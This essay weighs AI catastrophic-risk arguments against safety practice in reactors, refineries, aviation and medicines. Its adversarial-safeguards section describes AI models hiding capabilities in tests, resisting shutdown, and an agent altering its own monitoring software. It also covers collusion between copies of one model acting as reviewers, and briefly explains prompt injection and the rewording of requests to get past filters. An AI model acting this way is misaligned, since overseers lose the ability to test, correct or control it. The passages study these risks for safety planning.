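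Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, prefers the example of jet engines. In his account, summarised in *Why They Disagree* (2025), nobody began with a general theory of safe turbojets. Engineers refined the designs over decades, and the improvements also made the engines safer. But those engineers had decades to do this, and they could take a failed engine apart to find the cause, such as a cracked blade.

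Specialists in safety cases think AI developers have given up too much of the traditional method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers mostly finish a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly change training to limit what a model learns about weapons, or consider the dangers of a new design before building it.

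Feakins and colleagues are right that this would produce better evidence than a final round of tests, but it would not close the gap completely. An aircraft designer can calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, whereas an AI developer who removes some training data has to train the model to find out the effect.

Research on the inside of models may narrow the gap further. Many researchers had assumed that *neurons*, the small units of calculation in a network, were too muddled to interpret, and had built extra tools to separate out the concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can be used to describe a computation in terms of a few active parts just as well as one of the main tools for doing so, and used this to trace which neurons contribute to a model's output. The work makes the premise less absolute, but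 tracing a behaviour that someone has already noticed is easier than predicting one that nobody has seen. Of the four premises, this one applies most plainly to today's systems.

### Safeguards against an adversary

The barrier calculation for a reactor assumes that failures are accidental, like a broken pump, rather than the result of someone repeatedly trying to get past the barriers. Suppose an AI company uses two independent filters, each of which misses 1 dangerous request in 100. Together they would miss 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for requests that arrive by chance, but a determined user can write a program that rewords the same request 10,000 times. On average one version would get through, and a user who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts.

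This part of the premise already applies to current models. The more worrying version is that an AI system might itself look for ways round its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways this could undermine risk management. A model might hide a dangerous capability during tests (*sandbagging*), or it might get round the restrictions on its use. An agent might also resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its task. The paper presents these as possibilities that a safety plan has to cover.

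Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, designs safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, he judges how useful several fields are for dealing with such a model. He thinks safety engineering has the most methodical way of showing that a system is very unlikely to fail, but he rejects it as the best comparison because it mostly deals with unexpected interactions between parts that people designed, and mostly has no adversary. Computer security has adversaries, but it too usually concerns parts that engineers understand individually.

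The closest match, in his view, is protection against insiders, such as bank tellers who might steal from customers. A bank has to give its tellers access to accounts so that they can work, and AI developers face the same trade-off when they give a model access to their computers. Developers have some advantages over banks, since they can watch a model constantly and stage realistic temptations to see what it does.

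One of the bank's best protections, having a second person approve each transfer, may fail for AI. Suppose 1 employee in 100 is corrupt and a randomly chosen colleague has to approve each transfer. The chance that both are corrupt is only about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an AI model is untrustworthy, and a second copy of the same model does the approving. If one copy would cheat, the other probably would too, so the chance that both would cheat stays close to 1 in 100. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A different model, or a person, would make a better reviewer.

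Shlegeris finds the closest match in method in adversarial risk analysis, a less familiar field that uses game theory to plan security. Los Angeles airport, for example, randomised its security to minimise what a terrorist could gain by planning around it. The airport's planners had a fair idea of what an attacker could do, but AI developers know less about the capabilities of future models.

These verdicts suggest that it would be hard to borrow a complete method from any one field. Safety engineers have good ways to argue that a system is safe enough, but they mostly leave out adversaries. Specialists in computer security and insider threats plan for adversaries, but they rely largely on checklists and staged attacks to judge whether their defences are good enough.

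Supporters of the engineering view can reply that nuclear regulators already deal with both. People who might attack a reactor have intentions, even though the reactor itself has none. The NRC rule that Shlegeris quotes requires a power plant to withstand cyberattacks and trained, armed attackers, including those with an insider who disables the alarms. To test this, NRC inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a model of the site. A mock enemy force then tries to reach enough safety equipment that it could damage the core, while the plant's guards try to stop it.

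An AI company could copy the NRC's exercise by paying a team to defeat its safeguards, or by testing them against a model trained to do so. But the NRC can specify the attackers' skills and weapons, which change slowly, while an AI developer has to guess at the abilities of its next model, which may itself be the adversary. The premise partly applies to today's systems and becomes more serious as agents improve. It doesn't require superintelligence, because an agent that can change its own monitoring software would have a reason to do so if the monitoring obstructed its task.

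### Whether there would be a second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares consider "the gap between before and after" the hardest part of alignment. Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so its developers can make mistakes and try again. After the gap, it could succeed if it tried, so their methods have to work the first time, even though developers can test them only on the weaker systems.

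A failed space mission is much easier to recover from than a failure to align AI. Adler notes that a space agency that loses a Mars lander can build another with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars. He also stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider alignment impossible. They think people could solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if they could survive their errors.

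Adler argues that if we rely on detecting the failure early and turning the system off, the plan for detecting it has to work on the first try. He is torn, because extra protection seems like it should help. It would help if the protections failed independently, as the barriers in a reactor are meant to, but a system able to defeat one might be able to defeat them all.

The premise also depends on a forecast that critics dispute. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to be a point of no return. If capability grows steadily, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. According to *Why They Disagree*, LeCun similarly expects superintelligence to arrive through gradually smarter systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with weaker systems would prove little, just as tests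 on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

The speed of progress matters even to people who take the danger seriously. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, estimated that an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if researchers had three years to work with AI near human level before it became clearly superintelligent. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests how much the argument changes if that transition takes years.

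Kraus also questions whether a superhuman system would succeed in taking over. Intelligence is not the same as power, and people could make a takeover harder by protecting model weights, securing biology laboratories and using cheaper models to monitor stronger ones. So the full premise holds only if capability jumps past the point where tests are useful and a misaligned system could then overpower everyone else.

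Adler and Kraus both reject Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about extinction, but they still think even a small chance of it may be too high. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equates to 83 million expected deaths. However, nobody can calculate that chance from failure rates, as an engineer would for a pump, so the 1% figure is not enough to decide how much to spend on safety.

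The full premise is about future systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say, but a more limited version is closer to applying today. Stelling and colleagues give biological weapons made with AI's help as an example of harm that could be irreversible, and such an attack would not require superintelligence. A developer also cannot recall published model weights the way thalidomide's maker withdrew the drug. So the developer of one of today's open models may get a second attempt with its next model, but not with the copies already in use.

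Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts much of this premise but still draws on older industries. He argues that greater possible harm and shorter response times make it undesirable or infeasible to learn to coordinate through experience, as people working in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness did. He proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments state in advance what they would do in a given emergency. Their plans would go into a public registry, which would be used to look for gaps and conflicts.

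For example, an AI company might plan to shut down a model that a hospital's own plan relies on. A registry could reveal that conflict without anyone being hurt, but it could not show whether the shutdown would work against a system more capable than any the company had tested.

### Uses and failures that nobody can list

A safety engineer usually starts by listing what could go wrong. The list is fairly short for a pump because it has one job. General-purpose AI is used for many different tasks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that the capabilities and generality of the most advanced systems, and the depth of their use, may create major risks that are hard to anticipate fully.

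AI harms can also cross the boundaries between regulators, and it may not be clear which agency should respond. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. It may also be unclear what counts as an AI incident, such as whether slow psychological harm to some users qualifies. The nuclear industry, by contrast, has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand how serious one is.

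Some failures come from users and attackers combining ordinary abilities in new ways. In *prompt injection*, for instance, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it follows them. Lee and colleagues note that such behaviour is discovered only in conditions like real use. A designer who listed every part of the model could still miss it.

Khlaaf's practical reply is to restrict the system to stated tasks, users and settings, and to list the hazards within those limits. Lee and colleagues do something similar with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its developers can ask whether it treats bidders fairly and whether it does at least as well as the officials who previously did the job. But there may be no certified standard for the officials' own decisions. The supplier may also change the underlying model without telling the government,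 which could make the earlier evidence out of date.

The list can never be complete for a general assistant, but companies could try harder to extend it. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for identifying risks in general was 16%, but a company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 47%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has published, but the gap suggests that the lists are short partly because of the companies' choices. The premise applies to today's general-purpose systems, but much less to an AI system that does one job in a hospital or government office.

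Klyman and Piliero instead conclude from AI's generality that governments should limit conduct where they cannot limit capability. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between the US and Soviet navies without banning any type of ship. An AI version could require countries to notify one another of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Governments could agree to that without first listing everything a model might do, but it would help only with incidents that someone had noticed.

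## The view that we already live with such hazards

People who think the alarm about AI is overdone often point out that terrorists had explosives, germs and instructions for using them long before there were chatbots, and that societies coped. Three arguments follow from this, and people often treat them as one. The first is that only the harm AI adds to existing dangers should count. The second is that known dangers deserve attention before speculative ones. The third is that defenders kept up with earlier technologies and will keep up with AI. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, today's models might add little to the risk of a biological attack, even if defenders would cope badly with better models.

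### Counting only what AI adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a technology adds beyond what is already possible without it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, but consider bioterrorism no more an AI problem than an internet problem, because information about bioweapons is easy to find online. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that much of the relevant knowledge is "already available to anyone with above average search capabilities".

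Comparing a model with what is already available is the right way to decide whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile. If a model only tells an attacker what a search engine would, blocking its answer prevents nothing. But the test can be too strict. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of a paper on the dangers of open models, holds that the risk of bioweapons is a reason against releasing a model only if the model provides information unavailable elsewhere. A private tutor would fail that test because everything a tutor teaches is in textbooks, yet students learn faster with a tutor.

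A better test is whether more people succeed with the model than without it. In one laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices, but newer models may help more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 warning of AI-derived bioweapons and calling for more safeguards.

The answer also depends on the starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. If each new model makes a successful attack 5% more likely than the last one did, every release looks fairly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after 15 releases an attack is about twice as likely as at the start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls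 this "risk creep".

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen AI company safety policies published by that October included comparisons with rivals. OpenAI's policy let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would have to judge the rival's safeguards from outside. A second poorly protected model would also worsen harms that grow with the number of people using such models, like bad health advice.

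European transport regulators also use marginal comparisons, but they do so to keep standards up. Under a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym, a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people.

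### Dealing with known dangers first

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that AI's real problems should take priority. In another article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the AI industry for the story that its products could destroy humanity. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. Marcus proposed an FDA-style review of AI to the Senate in 2023 and is not asking for less oversight.

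Narayanan and Kapoor give a fuller justification. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements revealed the answer. By contrast, no measurement today could establish whether a nuclear war will break out in the next decade.

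Inequality, mass surveillance and the loss of whole occupations are less speculative than the catastrophic risks of AI, since earlier technologies had similar effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms would matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

A priority list based on that "if" is no use to someone who doubts it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack any sound basis and differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for extinction, but it also makes it hard to be confident that the risk belongs at the bottom of the list. The astronomers took a 2% chance as a reason to keep measuring YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI's risks, so on this point they are closer to the people they criticise than the slogans about fantasies suggest.

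The priority argument also assumes that worrying about extinction takes time or money away from present harms. That may be true of a legislature that passes one AI bill a year, but less obviously true of researchers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is about harms that build up through everyday use, without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. It argues that these harms need sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do".

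### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, which can transform society but takes decades to spread and stays under human control. Their main argument is that the best place to defend against misuse is at the target of an attack, rather than in the model.

A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a model must either refuse many honest customers or help some thieves. An email filter can look for suspicious patterns, and a browser can block the fake website linked in the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA and controls on dangerous materials. The evidence on refusals supports preferring these outside defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could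 still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admired the essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He thought AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulations that keep dangerous products off the market.

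Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which sets out three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

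An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, requiring approval for new medicines is only mildly extraordinary. The requirement is precautionary, but the company that makes a drug is responsible for its side effects, and legislators set up the system in the ordinary way. A law requiring AI companies to test their models before release would be about as extraordinary if it aimed to prevent accidents, but it would also have the second mark if it aimed to prevent misuse.

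Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting AI largely by comparing it with uranium. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The effort was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are common knowledge, rival states can match the leading models within months, and the public can use models that are at most a few months behind. A government that wanted the public to wait longer would have to restrict open models, and even paid access to closed ones, which would mean licensing what companies may publish.

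The *International AI Safety Report* estimated less precisely in late 2025 that open models were less than a year behind. Advanced chips are also a partial bottleneck, at least for training new models. Still, if restriction delays access by only months, its value depends on how defenders use that time. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos model to secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early warning can help, and they call the project important but insufficient.

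People who hold this view also cite as a precedent Senator Dianne Feinstein's attempt to ban bomb-making instructions from the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) describes the worry at the time about online publications such as *The Big Book of Mischief*. The first draft of the bill would have made it a crime to distribute any such information, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

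The other precedent is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for the authorities to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Both precedents show that a government can overreact to a new technology, but neither closely resembles an AI model that could help with a pathogen. A homemade bomb kills people within range of the blast, whereas a pathogen can spread. Encryption mostly protects people, so restricting it weakened defenders. American law also still controls explosives themselves by requiring anyone buying dynamite to have a federal licence or permit. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for guarding materials instead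 of information, but that approach only works against attacks that need materials somebody can guard.

They acknowledge that the past transitions they cite caused harm. In the early years of internet attacks, they write, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. They also do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. Long experience with software-testing tools has helped large technology companies more than it has helped rural hospitals.

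Their forecast of slow adoption in safety-critical work may also be proving wrong. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is quickly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to safeguard against the risks. If so, a power company could become more dependent on AI before it has a way to cope without it.

Resilience is still mostly a proposal. In biology, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* objects that "we don't have these biodefense measures in place", and predicts many deaths if developers publish sufficiently capable models before those measures exist. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have done too little. They call the American record on resilience underwhelming and suspect that restrictions appeal to politicians partly because a president can impose them alone.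 In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still describe resilience as "the most neglected component" of the response, and are founding a non-profit to work on it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, some of their proposals would be dangerous. Open models spread defensive tools widely and prevent a few companies from controlling the market, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course, which would be difficult once developers had published the weights.

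### Does the balance ever change?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues from history that AI is unlikely to give attackers a lasting advantage. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and a criminal's phone now has more power than the largest computers of that time, but hackers have not taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased.

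Tabarrok's longest record covers deaths in war from 1400 onwards. The share of the world's population killed in conflict each year rises and falls sharply but shows almost no long-run trend, although muskets, railways, aircraft and nuclear weapons all arrived during that period. He concludes that people who expect AI to be different bear the burden of proof.

The numbers come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), the catalogue aims to include every political conflict that killed at least 32 people in a year, counting civilians and deaths from hunger and disease. It is incomplete, especially for the distant past and outside Europe, and Brecke thought it could easily grow by a fifth or more. Where he had no death toll, Our World in Data entered 32. It also spread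 each war's deaths evenly over the years the war lasted, which understates the deaths in the worst years. These data can rule out a very large change in the death rate, but not a modest one.

The "stable" rate also varies widely, mostly between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With today's population of 8.3 billion, that would be 83,000 to 8.3 million deaths a year. A technology could cause a war at the top of that range without disturbing the long-run pattern.

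Deaths in war also don't measure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Machine guns and trenches favoured defenders in the First World War, but millions died anyway, partly because governments kept ordering attacks. A worldwide average can also hide the destruction of one side. The Spanish landed in Mexico with steel weapons and horses, and local allies and smallpox helped them bring down the Aztec empire about two years later, in 1521. The world's death rate later returned to its usual range. The genome figures are even weaker evidence, because cheaper DNA reading does not by itself help anyone make a pathogen.

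In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok explains why he expects the balance to recover. He compares fears about AI with predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out, which assumed that prices would rise but nobody would find substitutes. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would respond by paying for any defence that cost less than the ships it would otherwise lose. Owners of more valuable targets can afford to spend more on defending them.

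Tabarrok also uses the example of presidential assassinations. Accurate rifles let a killer shoot from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. But it had John F. Kennedy's open-topped car armoured and fitted with a permanent roof only after a gunman with a rifle killed him in it in 1963.

The theory works best when a defence exists, the defender can pay for it, and the first successful attack is survivable. A navy protecting its aircraft carriers usually meets all three conditions, but a school with an old computer network may be unable to pay for a defence, however valuable the records are to its pupils. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (pt. 1)* addresses the third condition, arguing that releasing early versions and learning from the results is not a workable way to make potentially catastrophic technologies safe.

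### Survival as evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) shows with a series of examples that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Mueller sees the alarm about AI as part of the same pattern.

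But nobody could have compiled a list of extinction predictions that came true, because no one would be left to record them. Historians will always find that humanity has survived, whether the chance of surviving was 99% or 1%. Some of the predictions may also have failed because people took them seriously. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, and in the Second World War fear of retaliation helped keep armies from using them in battle.

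This objection is weaker against Tabarrok than against Mueller. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of survivors to record it, and no such war has happened since 1400. The record is therefore decent evidence that new weapons do not usually lead to ever larger wars, but much weaker evidence about a hazard that would leave no survivors. Tabarrok allows that AI might cross some threshold that earlier technologies did not, but wants evidence before accepting that it will.

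Surviving one hazard does not justify accepting another, because the second adds to the total risk. *Marginal Risk is BS* describes a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. A second, equally careless laboratory raises the chance of at least one pandemic that year to about 21%.

A critic of the post replied that risks do not always add up so neatly, and the post's author agreed. In the critic's example, three companies each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, and without the third company it would still be 86%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only three percentage points, although together they have created nearly all the risk.

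Supporters of resilience can accept this arithmetic. Better screening of DNA orders reduces the danger from terrorists whether they use a textbook or a chatbot, so a new hazard makes the screening more valuable. The arithmetic is a bigger problem for anyone who cites existing dangers only as a reason to do nothing about a new one.

Many of those existing dangers are tolerable only because governments regulate them strictly. People board airliners without much worry because manufacturers have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation, where companies competed by cutting corners until regulation made them bear the cost. Thompson likewise says it is normal for a new technology to go through an early period of "safety chaos", followed by regulation.

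Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they favour regulation too. They want existing agencies to regulate AI where people use it, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They object mainly to controls on who may develop or publish a model. Their approach suits an autopilot, which an aviation regulator has to approve anyway. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot on a home computer, where no regulator oversees the user. If that user plans a biological attack, the first outsider able to stop it may be the company that receives an order for DNA.

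## How warning systems work in reactors, plants, aircraft and medicines

Safety around a hazard depends partly on detecting danger and alerting someone who understands the warning, can respond and does so in time. Reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and medicines all have systems for this, but each industry has had a serious failure in which the warnings came and people did not act on them in time.

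### A misleading light at Three Mile Island

A reactor's instruments constantly measure temperature, pressure, water levels and radiation. When a reading crosses a set limit, an alarm sounds and a label lights up on a panel in the control room. Some readings also trigger an automatic shutdown. For the rest, the operators have to work out what has gone wrong.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water to carry heat away, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the automatic system correctly shut the reactor down within seconds. But the valve then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water drained out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

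A light on the control panel showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the electric power that opened it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it was still open. A sensor on the valve could have shown its position.

The operators also had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. A high level there normally meant the system had plenty of water. This time, steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank, so the level rose even as the core lost water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Before 7 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water. About half of it melted, although the containment building held most of the radioactive material.

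The temperature of the drain pipe behind the relief valve also indicated that the valve was open. One emergency procedure required operators to close a backup valve if the pipe reached 130°F (54°C), and another treated 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the relief valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe at around 200°F for some time before the accident, so these limits no longer worked as warnings, and the shift supervisor dismissed readings of about 230°F.

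About 100 alarms went off within minutes. A shift supervisor later testified that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Craig Faust, an operator, said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it "wasn't giving us any useful information".

### Alarm floods

Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. It happens because the parts of a plant are connected. If a pump stops, the flow through it falls, the tank upstream fills up, the tank downstream runs low, and whatever the pump was cooling gets hotter. Each change can set off its own alarm, and the operator has to work out which one points to the original fault. Computers made this worse because adding an alarm, which used to require its own wiring and a space on the panel, now costs almost nothing.

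A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open. A valve indicator had also misled operators at Three Mile Island. The Milford Haven operators kept feeding liquid in, and some of it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The liquid eventually reached a pipe that could not take the load, and the pipe broke, releasing fuel that exploded. The blast injured 26 people but killed nobody.

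*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists too many alarms, which made the operators less effective, and control screens that gave no overview of the process. It also lists a modification that nobody had properly assessed and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might therefore not have prevented the explosion, but they would have made it easier to see that the vessel was filling up.

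The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* recommends documenting what the operator should do about each alarm and limiting alarms to a number that one person can monitor. Later standards put figures on that limit. The British guide EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by an association of industrial equipment users, recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. It recommends no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, when the operators at Three Mile Island had about ten times as many.

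The American standard ISA-18.2 also narrows the definition of an alarm to a signal that needs a timely response from the operator. To apply it, engineers review each of a plant's alarms and ask what the operator should do, how much time there is, and what would happen if nobody responded. If the operator has nothing to do, they remove the alarm or send the information to a log. They can also program the system to hide alarms that follow from a known cause, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that an operator has just switched off.

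A plant can meet these targets and still be dangerous if a critical alarm fails. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, because its level gauge had stuck and a separate high-level switch failed. No alarm warned the staff, and the petrol vapour exploded.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 events are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

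Real alarms: 10 × 90% = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

The chance that the first dozen alarms will all be false is about one in three. An operator who sees twelve false alarms in a row may reasonably conclude that the detector is useless, even though it catches nine out of ten dangerous events.

Even if the detector caught all 10 dangerous events, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only to 9%. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of harmless events, nearly half of its alarms would be real. Designers can often reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector will then usually miss more of the real dangers.

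A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose another test with the same accuracy examines the 109 events that the detector flagged. It would leave about 8 real alarms and 1 false one, but it would also miss one more dangerous event. As with a reactor's backup pumps, this works only if the two tests fail independently.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what people have to do about each alarm. Looking at a screen 109 times to catch nine dangerous events is worthwhile, but few towns would tolerate 100 needless evacuations. Even when alarms are easy to check, frequent false ones can make people slower to respond to a real one.

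Air traffic controllers receive many nuisance alerts. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes research on 607 automatic alerts that two aircraft might be too close. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. An estimated 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and controllers near airports did not respond to 44% of them. None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error, so the controllers were right to ignore them, but this experience also teaches controllers to expect that the next alert will not matter.

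### Seconds of warning in the air

Airliners carry their own collision-avoidance equipment, known as TCAS, which works without a controller. It sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose equipment automatically replies with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates how long the aircraft have until they are closest:

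time = distance ÷ closing speed

A collision warning based on the time left before impact gives airline crews the same time to react whether the aircraft are closing quickly or slowly, which a warning at a fixed distance would not. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots each have a closing speed of 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so they have 30 seconds left when they are 8 nautical miles apart. An airliner catching up with another at a closing speed of 60 knots has 30 seconds left when it is half a nautical mile behind.

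The calculation is less useful when aircraft converge very slowly, because they can be dangerously close while the estimated time is still long. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which the FAA gives as 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles for the milder of its two warnings, depending on the sensitivity setting.

The milder warning, a *traffic advisory*, comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre in response. A *resolution advisory* comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and is an instruction to manoeuvre, for example to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft do not both go the same way.

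Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 showed the danger of conflicting instructions. A controller told one crew to descend while TCAS told them to climb, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

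Airliners have a separate device to warn pilots that they may hit the ground. Early versions measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if that height was shrinking too quickly. The United States required them on large airliners from the mid-1970s, and crashes in which pilots flew a working airliner into the ground became much rarer there. Controllers began to get automatic low-altitude warnings at about the same time, so the cockpit device does not explain the whole decline.

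A sensor that points straight down also gives little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its alarm began, and 159 people died. Newer equipment compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give the crew up to about a minute of warning.

### Close calls before the Washington collision

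On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

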